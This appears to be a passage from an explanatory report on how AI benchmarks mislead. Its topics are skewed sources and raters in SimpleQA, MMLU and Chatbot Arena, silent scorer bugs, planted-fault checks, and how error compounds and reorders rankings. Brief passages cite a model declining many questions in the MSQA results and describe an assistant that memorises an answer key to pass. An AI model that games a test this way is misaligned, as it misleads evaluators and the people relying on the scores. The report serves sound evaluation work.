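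A pooled result can also hide a model's disagreement with one group. Omar and colleagues developed a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test substitutes the model's rating for one of three human ratings on each item and measures how much disagreement changes. The model passes if the data show that disagreement increases by less than 10%. In simulations with two groups of raters, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

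Omar and colleagues then applied the test to DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Four models passed when they pooled all the raters and used each model's best prompt. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters.

A model can fail the test because the data are too uncertain, so a failure doesn't prove that the model disagrees with a group. Agreement among the pooled human raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test, compared with 0.38 on a set of moral judgments and 0.88 on identifying objects in pictures. The three models passed when the raters were pooled, but that is still poor evidence that they could replace raters from every group.

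A more varied panel would bring in more views, but someone would still have to decide how much each group's votes count. The agency can avoid that decision by not scoring the assistant's opinion on whether the law should allow such evictions. Instead, it can ask advisers from each side whether the assistant described their position fairly, and publish the two groups' ratings separately. Whether the law currently allows these evictions is a question of fact, so that part still needs an answer key, and an assistant that presents it as opinion should lose the mark.

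## Checking where the questions and the judges come from

The choice of sources can distort a whole benchmark even if every answer key is right, much as the make-up of a panel can decide the answer to a political question. In the invented example, the agency serves five countries, but 400 of its 500 four-option questions come from one country's advice pages, because that government publishes the most. An assistant gets 92% of those 400 questions right and 70% of the other 100. Its overall score of 87.6% understates how well it does for people in the first country and greatly overstates this for everyone else.

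### Recording and counting the sources

The agency can find this imbalance in four steps:

1. For each item, record the page it came from, the page's language, the country it applies to, the type of knowledge it tests and who wrote it.
2. Count the items under each heading, and under combinations such as country and writer.
3. Compare the counts with the people in the benchmark's claim, who are adults in the countries the agency serves.
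4. Report a separate score for each group, with the number of items behind it.

The type of knowledge might be a deadline, an amount of money, a procedure or a judgment about someone's circumstances. A code can replace the writer's name. Staff should fill in the record as they write each item, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

One number can summarise how concentrated the items are. If $p_i$ is the share of items from country $i$, the effective number of countries is

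$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If five countries have equal shares, $N$ is 5. The agency's main country has 80% of the items and the other four have 5% each, so $N$ is $1/(0.64+4\times0.0025)$, or about 1.5. The same formula works for writers and source pages. But $N$ could be high for countries even if all of one country's questions came from a single page, so the agency also needs the combined counts.

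For the judges, the agency should also record where its advisers trained and worked, who wrote the rubrics, and which company made the model judge.

### Colombian towns in SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote them. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had to be wrong. A second trainer then answered independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two trainers' answers matched.

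In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited all 4,326 questions and found that 117 of them, or one in 37, ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Each of these could pass OpenAI's checks, which mostly looked at one question at a time.

The cluster makes a simple count of countries misleading. By the audit's count, 362 questions (8.4%) are about the Global South, a loose term for Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Colombia accounts for 128 of these, and all but 11 of those are about founding dates. Without Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

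Zahra and colleagues trace the 117 questions to one contributor. That is plausible, but they must have inferred it, because OpenAI's release doesn't identify who wrote each question, as Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleQA Verified*. They made a cleaned-up version of the benchmark at Google, counted 119 such questions rather than 117, and suspected that the trainers' incentives were to blame. A trainer who has to produce many hard, checkable questions can save time by working through a list of obscure facts. Haas, Yona and colleagues also found eight questions about the codes of Indian vehicle registration offices and seven about when things happened in *South Park*.

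The Colombian questions can't have changed SimpleQA scores by much. A model that got 55% of the other questions right would score 53.5% overall if it missed all 117 and 56.2% if it got them all right. When Haas and colleagues removed questions until no two shared a source, the set shrank by 28.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only fell from 55.1 to 54.3. They also kept harder questions where they could, which would have lowered the score by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing shared sources. Still, the cluster is a bigger problem for claims about SimpleQA's coverage than for the scores.

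SimpleQA also tests a narrow range of knowledge, since about a third of its answers are dates. Zahra and colleagues give the example of Sonsón, a Colombian municipality with an official founding year. That year fits the format well, but the history of the people who lived there before it was founded does not. Adding questions about more countries wouldn't fix this if they also asked for founding dates.

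### Whether every question requires English sources

In the audit, Zahra and colleagues rated each SimpleQA question from 0 to 2 on six kinds of cultural narrowness. On the scale for sources, 2 means that only English archives can answer the question, and 1 means "Primarily English; alternatives exist". Every question got a 1, so by their own rubric no question requires English sources. This contradicts the audit's abstract, which claims that every question requires verification in English-language archives.

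English-language sources account for 99% of the dataset's 15,401 links (39.6% lead to English Wikipedia and 59.4% to other sources). The remaining 1.0% lead to Wikipedia in other languages. But a link shows only which page a trainer used, and another page might have worked just as well. For example, a Spanish speaker could probably check the founding year of a Colombian town without reading any English. Of the 159 links to non-English Wikipedia, 72 are to Spanish entries on Colombian municipalities.

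The identical scores may also come from the way the audit applied the rubric. Zahra and colleagues began with an automated rule, and all 4,326 questions received a 1 for sources. So did all 600 prompts sampled from Chatbot Arena, although 142 of those weren't in English and many chatbot requests don't have a factual source. Two people also scored 52 of the SimpleQA questions by hand. Their agreement on sources was 0.566, which would be undefined if both had given every question a 1, so at least one of them must have used another score. They agreed less often than chance would predict on two other dimensions, individualist framing and the absence of the Global South.

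Most of the gap in the audit's main comparison comes from the score for sources. Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western science. On the rubric, where a higher score means a narrower question, these averaged 0.64 and SimpleQA's questions averaged 1.78. The new questions all got 0 for sources and SimpleQA's all got 1, so sources account for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap. On the other five dimensions combined, the new questions averaged 0.64 and SimpleQA's averaged 0.78.

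They also report that questions about the Global South scored as narrower than others even without Colombia. However, the three groups in that comparison add up to 4,326 questions, the full dataset, so the 128 Colombian questions they meant to exclude were probably counted in another group. The finding about founding dates doesn't depend on the rubric and is much stronger than these comparisons.

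### Who writes to Chatbot Arena

The audit's other subject was Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats from the researchers who ran the site. English made up 76.3% of the sample and Chinese 1.8%, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a similar English share for the full collection, at 777,453 conversations, or 77.7%.

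For comparison, Zahra and colleagues use an estimate that 25.9% of internet users speak English. They credit the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but their reference list has no source from that agency. The list does include Internet World Stats, whose estimate for March 2020 was also 25.9%. A newer estimate might well differ, but is unlikely to close a gap of 50 points.

They conclude that Arena ranks models by what English-speaking early adopters prefer. The conversations are only indirect evidence for this. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected them for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023 from three parts of the website, including one where people chatted with a single model and made no comparisons. Nearly half of the conversations were with one model, Vicuna-13B. The collection contains no votes, so the 76.3% applies to the people who wrote prompts,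 who may differ from the people who voted. Language is also a poor guide to nationality, since an engineer in Mumbai may write to a chatbot in English. However, Zheng and colleagues say most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers, which supports the claim about early adopters.

Even if most voters wrote in English, speakers of other languages might rank the models in the same order. An audit can test this by calculating a separate ranking for each language with enough votes. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with an analysis of their languages, so a new audit wouldn't have to rely on data from 2023.

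A benchmark can also recruit its judges locally. *compar:IA* (2026) describes an arena that the French government runs to collect prompts and votes in French. The arena has its own published ranking of models, which would probably be better evidence for a French public service than a global ranking, if enough people have voted.

### How much of MMLU depends on culture

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how many of MMLU's exam-style questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture or place. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three people reviewed each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers marked it as requiring the same one of these kinds of knowledge.

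By this test, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Of those tied to a region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Together, these made up 84.9% of the regional questions and about 16% of the whole sample. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% needed knowledge of Western culture, usually that of the United States. Reviewers marked 68% of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics.

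Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 in each of 42 languages, once on the culturally sensitive questions and once on the remaining 2,058. They compared both rankings with the one from all 2,850 questions. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving a total of 7.3 places. On the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving a total of 3.7 places.

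Culture is only one possible reason for the difference. The 2,058 other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one more closely. A set of 792 questions also gives noisier scores. The two sets cover different subjects too: the humanities supply 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the rest. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to draw random sets of 792 questions with a similar mix of subjects and see how much the rankings changed.

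The mix of subjects affected the scores. In the full set, models did better on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the large share of humanities and social science, where models are generally stronger. In a smaller version with 200 sensitive questions and 200 others, models did worse on the sensitive ones. Anyone who reports benchmark scores by group should check that the groups cover similar subjects before attributing a gap to culture.

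### Why translation doesn't solve the problem

An MMLU question about US law is still about US law after it is translated into Hindi. A model could get a high score in Hindi by knowing a lot about America, so the score would be weak evidence that it could help someone in India with a legal problem.

Translation can also introduce errors. When Singh and colleagues had people review machine translations of MMLU questions, the reviewers edited 36.9% of them. Some of the edits would have been minor, but an unclear translation can lower a model's score on questions it would answer correctly if they were translated clearly.

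Even a perfect translation could leave the agency with a wrong answer key. Suppose the first country gives tenants one month to report a lodger's rent, and a neighbouring country gives them two. If the agency translates the question for use in the neighbouring country but keeps the original key, an assistant that correctly answers "two months" loses the mark, while one that answers "one month" gains it. Someone who knows the neighbouring country's rules has to write a new question, or at least a new key.

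### Benchmarks built from local material

Several benchmarks start from local material instead. INCLUDE uses multiple-choice questions from regional exams in 44 languages. BLEnD asks about everyday routines in 16 countries. CulturalBench has 1,227 questions about 45 countries, all written by people and independently checked by others. Exam questions suit a test of official knowledge but leave out much of what people do at home or at work, which BLEnD is better suited to cover. Questions about daily life are harder to mark, though, because they often have several right answers.

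The most recent results come from *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote each question from local sources such as reference works, government sites and regional forums. Every answer is a single fact that shouldn't change, and reviewers checked it against the source. The table gives scores for five of the 21 models. Each score combines the share of all questions the model got right with its accuracy on those it tried to answer.

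| Model | All 11 languages | English | Chinese | French | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 66.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 68.9 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro-H | 44.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

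These were leading models in July 2026, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, so its lead deserves some caution, though grading only involved checking whether each response contained the reference answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 in French but scored only 11.3 in Chinese. Much of that drop may come from declining to answer rather than from mistakes. Across all the languages, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions, and it gave the fewest wrong answers of any model, at 21.7%. A tenant can look elsewhere if an assistant declines to answer, but she may act on a wrong answer, so the agency should publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each country.

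Scores for different languages aren't directly comparable because, according to Chen and colleagues, the Thai and Portuguese questions tend to be easier, while the Japanese ones include more deep history. A model that scores 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese doesn't necessarily know more about Thailand than about Japan. Comparing two models in the same language is safer, but most languages have only 80 to 95 questions, so chance could move a score by about ten points in either direction.

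The models' ranking also depended on where the questions came from. Among the models that Chen and colleagues could compare, one version of Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from second on SimpleQA to eighth on MSQA, while a version of GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked facts or just struggled with the languages. Translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5 in a side test, so missing knowledge was the larger problem. They then searched for direct evidence in English for the 913 questions in other languages and found it for only 43. Zahra and colleagues could test their claim about English archives by searching for evidence in other languages for a random sample of SimpleQA's questions.

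### The anthropologists' objection

Benchmark makers who use local sources still have to decide what counts as culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks and argued that most treat culture as a set of fixed facts or survey answers. It describes CulturalBench, and to some extent BLEnD, as testing recall of facts about a nation or region. Anthropologists tend to see culture as something people practise, argue about and change.

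One of their objections is that benchmarks treat each country as a single culture. A question about what families in a country eat at a festival may have different answers in the capital, in a village and in a migrant family. Another is that benchmarks let a few annotators speak for everyone, although annotators on online platforms are more likely to be urban and Western. MSQA has a version of the first problem, because its 80 Spanish questions have to represent all Spanish speakers.

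AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend using realistic situations, involving communities in writing and checking the questions, and testing models in context. These changes would make a benchmark more expensive and harder to mark. CulturalBench had already criticised earlier tests for relying on Wikipedia and narrow survey formats, and had tried to fix part of the problem.

How much the objection matters depends on what the benchmark measures. The agency's four-option questions are about the law, which differs between countries, so it makes sense to group them by country, or by region where regions set their own rules. The objection matters more for the open questions, because telling a tenant to confront her landlord in writing may be good advice in one community and risky in another within the same country. For these questions, the agency should ask tenants' groups and migrants' organisations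 to supply real situations and comment on the answers, and it shouldn't assume that one adviser can speak for a whole country.

### Weighting the score by users

When the agency has a score for each country, it can estimate how often the assistant would be right for the people who use the service:

$$\text{weighted score}=\sum_g u_g s_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the score for group $g$, and $u_g$ is that group's share of users. The ordinary score uses each group's share of the questions instead, which gives $0.8\times92+0.2\times70=87.6\%$. If half of the users live in the first country and half in the other four, the weighted score is $0.5\times92+0.5\times70=81\%$. A rival that scored 86% in both groups would rank lower on the ordinary score but higher once the scores are weighted by users.

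MSQA's results contain a real reversal of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 leads Doubao-2.0-Pro-H by 49.0 to 44.3 overall. For a service with equal numbers of English and French speakers, the lead would grow to roughly 64 to 51. With equal numbers of English and Chinese speakers, Doubao would win by about 55 to 35. (A simple average is only approximate for this type of score.)

Weighting makes the result less certain, because it gives the 100 questions from the smaller countries as much influence as the other 400. The margin of error on the agency's score rises from about 2.8 points either way to 4.7. With 250 questions from each group, the margin would be about 3.3. Weighting can correct the balance of a score, but to learn more about the smaller countries, the agency has to write more questions from them.

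The agency also has to choose the weights. Its record of past enquiries is the obvious source, but that record leaves out people who gave up or never found the service, and they may be the people the agency most needs to reach. Weighting by users can also hide poor results for a small group. If only 5% of users lived outside the first country, the weighted score would be 90.9%, and the assistant would pass despite getting three in ten of those users' questions wrong.

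The agency should therefore set a minimum score for each country when it makes a decision about unsupervised advice. The current test, with 25 questions per country, is too small for this. If the minimum were 90%, an assistant that gets only 80% of a country's rules right would still pass about one time in ten, and one that gets exactly 90% right would fail almost half the time.

### When a narrow test is enough

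No benchmark can cover everyone, and a narrow test, such as one on US law, is sound if people draw an equally narrow conclusion from it. SimpleQA can be defended this way, because Wei and colleagues state that it tests models only on short questions with one verifiable answer, and they leave open whether the result extends to longer responses. Zahra and colleagues accept that OpenAI was clear about this, but they object to people treating the score as a measure of what a model knows in general.

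The defence only works if the stated limits cover the ways the benchmark is actually narrow, and SimpleQA's stated limits are mostly about the form of the questions. Wei and colleagues report that Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them, but they don't warn that some regions have little coverage. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) lists diversity as an aim, with topics from science to video games. A careful reader could respect every stated limit and still take the score as evidence about short factual questions from anywhere in the world.

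For now, the agency would do well to make a narrower claim and call the 400 questions a test of the first country's housing and benefit rules. The assistant's 92% would then be a pass, and if qualified advisers also accepted its answers to real enquiries, staff could stop reviewing its advice in that country. They would have to keep reviewing its advice in the other four countries until the agency had written enough questions to test it on those countries' rules, and people there would wait longer for a reply in the meantime.

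## Testing the checks and adding up the remaining error

A broken check can give the same clean result as a working one, so nobody looks for the fault. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), researchers found that their software had loaded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but had never run them, so programs that solved nothing could pass. They withheld the affected scores and dropped the models trained with the faulty scoring. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, describes a mismatch between two programs that recorded every failed script as a success. Either team could have exposed its fault by submitting one answer it knew to be wrong.

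The agency relies on checks for misread answers, wrong keys and biased judging. Before it trusts a clean result from any of them, it needs to know that the check can find a fault.

### Five failures in one audit

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what went wrong when they audited five safety benchmarks. They tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 questions from each benchmark, which gave ten results. They edited the questions in three ways. A change of format or wording should barely affect the score, but a change of substance, such as turning a toxic statement into a harmless one, should usually affect it a lot. They compared the effects with a ratio:

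$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{substance}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{format}},\ \Delta_{\text{wording}},\ 0.01)}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average size of the change in a question's score, and the 0.01 keeps the ratio finite when the other two figures are near zero. A ratio above 1 means the model responded more to changes in substance than to surface changes.

Some edits never reached the scorer. One changed the labels on the answer options, but the scorer built its prompts with separate code that didn't apply the change. For two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, the models always received the original labels, and their unchanged scores looked like evidence that labels didn't matter. Checking the prompts from an older program would not have revealed this fault, because almost all the edits worked there.

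Answer extraction distorted other results. The extraction program could read only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. If a new format made the answers easier or harder to read, the score changed even when the model's choices stayed the same.

The scoring also departed from the benchmarks' intended rules in three places. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the software treated the more stereotyped one as correct. Mistral scored 99% because it almost always preferred the stereotype, but the score looked like excellent fairness. On TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct answers first, and Qwen scored 100% in one run. On ToxiGen, which asks whether statements are toxic, the software searched for the two possible labels among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the software used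 a default answer. Changes of format and wording then had no effect on the results, which made the model appear perfectly stable.

A statistical mistake affected Li and colleagues' margins of error. Each edited question should have stayed paired with its original, but the software sampled the two sets separately. Suppose the agency tries a new layout and an assistant's score falls from 450 to 436, because 17 right answers become wrong and three wrong ones become right. Comparing the runs question by question gives a drop of 2.8 percentage points, plus or minus 1.7. Treating them as unrelated gives plus or minus 3.9, so a real effect could be mistaken for chance. Li and colleagues had no like-for-like comparison to show how much the mistake had changed their results.

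The ratio didn't suit every benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when a question mentions a different group. Its ratio should therefore be near zero, which would be a bad sign on a benchmark such as ToxiGen. Qwen's ratio on BBQ was zero, but the model got only 34% of the three-option questions right, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. Nobody could tell from the ratio alone whether the model was fair or the benchmark had failed to measure anything.

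Li and colleagues could not have confirmed any of their ten results, because a result had to pass six checks and two of these were still only proposals. Those two were stating each benchmark's type and testing for new faults after every repair. Both TruthfulQA results passed the other four checks. The lack of confirmed results is therefore no evidence against the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten verdicts changed after the repairs, which is more informative.

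The audit can't show how common such failures are. It covered only two models, and with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. The five failures are only the silent ones this team happened to encounter, and some known faults remained unrepaired.

### Planting known faults

Staff can test a check by planting a fault and seeing whether the check finds it. The agency could run three such tests:

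- For the answer-key audit, staff change 20 letters in a copy of the key to answers that were correct under old rules.
- For the parser, they write 50 responses whose letters they know, including some in bold, some without the requested answer line and some that discuss a second option.
- For the whole scoring program, they submit three invented assistants. One copies the key and should score 500. One always picks a letter that isn't in the key, one returns only blanks, and both should score zero.

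Suppose the advisers find 18 of the 20 planted errors and 27 real ones. If they catch 90% of all errors, the answer key originally had about 30 real ones, so about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which would leave between one and 12 real errors. The estimate also assumes real errors are no harder to find than planted ones. The planted answers should therefore come from old rules, because an adviser would notice a random wrong letter more easily.

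Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used planted faults to test the scorer of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. This scorer compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one the correct actions would produce. To create the correct version, it carries out those actions in the same database and doesn't undo them. This doesn't affect the first score, but Chen's own software scored each run again after the session had ended, when the scorer was comparing the correct solution with itself. An agent that said goodbye without doing anything could therefore pass the database test. When Chen replayed 4,320 runs against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

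Chen built 21 faulty versions of the scorer and ran them in three settings. In 57 of the 63 combinations, preliminary tests could distinguish the faulty scorer from the sound one. A set of eight checks caught 54 of the 57 and did not flag the sound one. One check tests that an agent fails if it does nothing, and another tests that the reference solution passes. Scoring the same run twice and comparing the verdicts caught none of the 57, because a faulty scorer can make the same mistake both times.

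The three misses all came from a version that suppressed error messages. The relevant check needed an error message, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a fault. The agency should investigate any "not applicable" result and not count it as a pass. Chen's checks also did not detect when the scorer accepted a wrong number that contained the right one, such as 150 when the answer was 50.

Chen designed all the planted faults, so 54 out of 57 doesn't measure how often the checks would catch unknown ones. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to planted-fault tests, which is partly why they published their own mistakes instead.

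Planted faults can also test someone else's benchmark. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) made small changes to correct chip designs and measured how many of the broken designs each benchmark test rejected. On RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark for models that write hardware designs, 72% of the 46 usable tests rejected fewer than 95% of the broken designs, and three rejected none. In Bhadra's own benchmark, all 60 tests at first seemed to reject at least 95%. After corrections, only 46 of the 60 did, partly because the original count had excluded some undetected faults as harmless without good reason.

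A check that flags everything will find every planted fault, so the agency should also run each check on sound material. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, planted one or two rule violations in some records of AI agents' actions and none in others, then asked two models to find them. The model that more often found both violations in a record also reported problems in 98 of the 100 records that had none. Xue's first answer key also listed only one violation for a planted change that broke two rules, so a model that reported the other violation lost marks for a correct finding.

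### Reading outputs and repeating the tests

Staff can only plant faults they have thought of, so they also need to read what goes into and comes out of the scorer. Li and colleagues introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the edits that had never reached the scorer, and they found it only by looking at the probabilities behind individual answers.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes a similar fault in LM Eval, a tool for running benchmarks. Its scorer for BBQ relied on the "unknown" answers being at fixed positions in a list, so it silently misclassified items when a dataset had a different layout. Running the code again would have given the same wrong result, but comparing a sample of its classifications with independently marked answers could have exposed the fault.

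After each repair, the agency should rescore the same saved responses and list every mark that changed. If the repair was meant to help the parser read bold letters, only the marks for responses with bold letters should change. Any other change may be a new fault. If nothing changes, the repair may not have reached the scorer, as happened when Li and colleagues first tried to fix the option labels. After rescoring, staff should repeat all the planted-fault tests, including those for parts of the program they didn't mean to alter.

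### Adding up the error

Several small faults can combine to make an assistant fail when it deserves to pass. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95% of questions like the agency's, and the agency scores it before fixing any of the 30 wrong answers (6%) in its 500-question answer key.

The assistant can earn a mark in two ways. It can be right on a question with a sound key, or it can be wrong on a question with a wrong key and happen to pick the same wrong letter. With four options, three of them wrong, that coincidence should happen about a third of the time if the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the key's:

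$$0.95\times0.94+\frac{0.05\times0.06}{3}=0.894$$

If the parser then misreads 2% of the answers that should have earned a mark, the score falls to $0.894\times0.98$, or about 87.6%. The wrong keys have cost the assistant 5.6 points and the parser another 1.8. For a true accuracy $a$, a share of wrong keys $k$ and a share of misread answers $m$, the expected score is

$$(1-m)\left[a(1-k)+\frac{(1-a)k}{3}\right]$$

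The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.876\times0.124}{500}}\approx0.029$$

or 2.9 points either way. The agency may have to calculate this itself, because only 22.8% of the testing tools in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* support estimates of uncertainty. Most scores would fall between 84.7% and 90.5%. The assistant would reach the 90% pass mark only about 6% of the time, although its true accuracy is five points above it.

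More questions would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't remove the faults. With 5,000 questions of the same quality, the expected score would still be 87.6%, and the assistant would almost certainly fail. If the agency instead corrected 27 of the 30 wrong keys, the expected score would rise to 92.6%, and the assistant would pass more than 98% of the time.

The agency could leave the keys unchanged and use the formula to work backwards from 87.6% to 95%, but this requires accurate error rates. If staff had found 12 wrong keys in a random sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10%. A score of 87.6% would then correspond to a true accuracy of between about 93% and more than 99%, even before allowing for sampling error in the score. Lowering the pass mark also requires accurate error rates, and would make it easier for an assistant that had learned the outdated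 rules to pass.

### Why a ranking can survive

The same faults may leave the order of two assistants unchanged. Suppose a rival's true accuracy is 92%. With 6% of the keys wrong, it scores 86.6% and the first assistant scores 89.4%. Misreading 2% of both assistants' answers lowers these scores to 84.9% and 87.6%. The first assistant still leads, by 2.7 points instead of 3, because each point of true accuracy adds about 0.9 points to either assistant's score. Similarly, when researchers removed 125 disputed medical questions, every model's score rose and the order hardly changed.

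Chance can still reverse a small gap. If the two assistants' mistakes are unrelated, the rival will score higher about one time in ten.

Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of machine-learning benchmarks, because they carry over from one dataset to another much better than accuracy figures do. Models' rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agree with their rankings on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

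Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Koyejo compares a benchmark that guides development to a compass, and one that declares a system ready to a certificate. Errors in the first kind mostly waste developers' own time, but errors in the second often harm people who had no say in the test, in the agency's case tenants.

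The two uses call for different ways of paying for labels. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on Hardt's research group, reports that when annotators are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect just one label per item. This makes sense for a ranking, because the same budget then covers more items, but it would be bad advice for the agency's pass mark, since extra questions don't restore the points an assistant loses to wrong answer keys.

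### When faults change the ranking

The ranking of the two assistants is much less reliable if the faults affect them unequally. The table gives their expected scores under different faults.

| Faults | First assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 6% wrong keys; 2% of both assistants' answers misread | 87.6% | 84.9% |
| 6% wrong keys; 5% of the first assistant's answers misread and none of the rival's | 84.9% | 86.6% |
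| 6% wrong keys, all matching the rival's mistakes; 2% of both assistants' answers misread | 87.6% | 96.0% |

In the last case, the rival has memorised the key or learned the same outdated rules. It gets 40 questions wrong but earns marks for 30 of them because its answers match errors in the key, so it passes easily while the better assistant fails. On the open questions, a reward for length could also put the weaker assistant ahead if it writes more.

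*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* found signs of this problem in image benchmarks. Correcting the labels didn't change the models' rankings on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but larger models reproduced the systematic labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones. With corrected ImageNet labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled items rose by just 6%.

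The τ-bench fault affected agents unequally too. It excused failures to change the database correctly, and some agents had more of these than others.

| Agent | Score with the fault | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was small enough to be due to chance, but it then trailed that model by 8.8 points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The corrected scores of the top two models are too close to tell which is better.

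Giving every model the same setting can also affect some more than others. Bhadra first limited all seven models to 4,096 output tokens, and three of them reached the limit without producing readable code on as many as 22 of the 60 tasks. When the limit was raised to 16,384, one model rose from fifth place to first. Bhadra had also improved the parser between the two runs, and the companies may have changed their models, so the higher limit may not explain the whole rise.

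When Berriche and colleagues standardised settings such as prompts, token limits and answer extraction in their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. In *SafetyRepro* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang ranked three small models on XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. They got all six possible rankings by changing only the settings of the testing software.

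The top of a ranking may be its least reliable part. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared a leaderboard's ranking of models with a ranking based on estimates of their general ability that allow for noise. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by estimated ability.

Hardt warns that language models' rankings are less stable than those from the ImageNet era. Developers now train models on different collections of web text, so a weaker model may rank above a stronger one because its training included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the top models.

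The agency can work out how unevenly a fault would have to affect the two assistants to change its choice. With the same 2% misreading rate, the first assistant leads its rival by about 13.5 marks, so 14 extra misread answers would put it behind. Staff can rule this out by reading the roughly 140 answers from the two assistants that the program marked wrong.

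## Publishing the limits before the score is used

The agency has now roughly estimated the size of each fault in its test, but the managers who will act on a score don't know about these faults. They need this information before any results arrive, because afterwards everyone involved will know which interpretation of the limits would help which assistant.

### Who relies on benchmark scores

AI companies use test scores to help decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every new frontier model before release. The tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may be dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. An internal advisory group weighs the scores with other evidence, such as tests by human experts, and company leaders make the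 final decision. The framework describes dangerous levels of ability in words and doesn't tie any of them to a named benchmark. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests.

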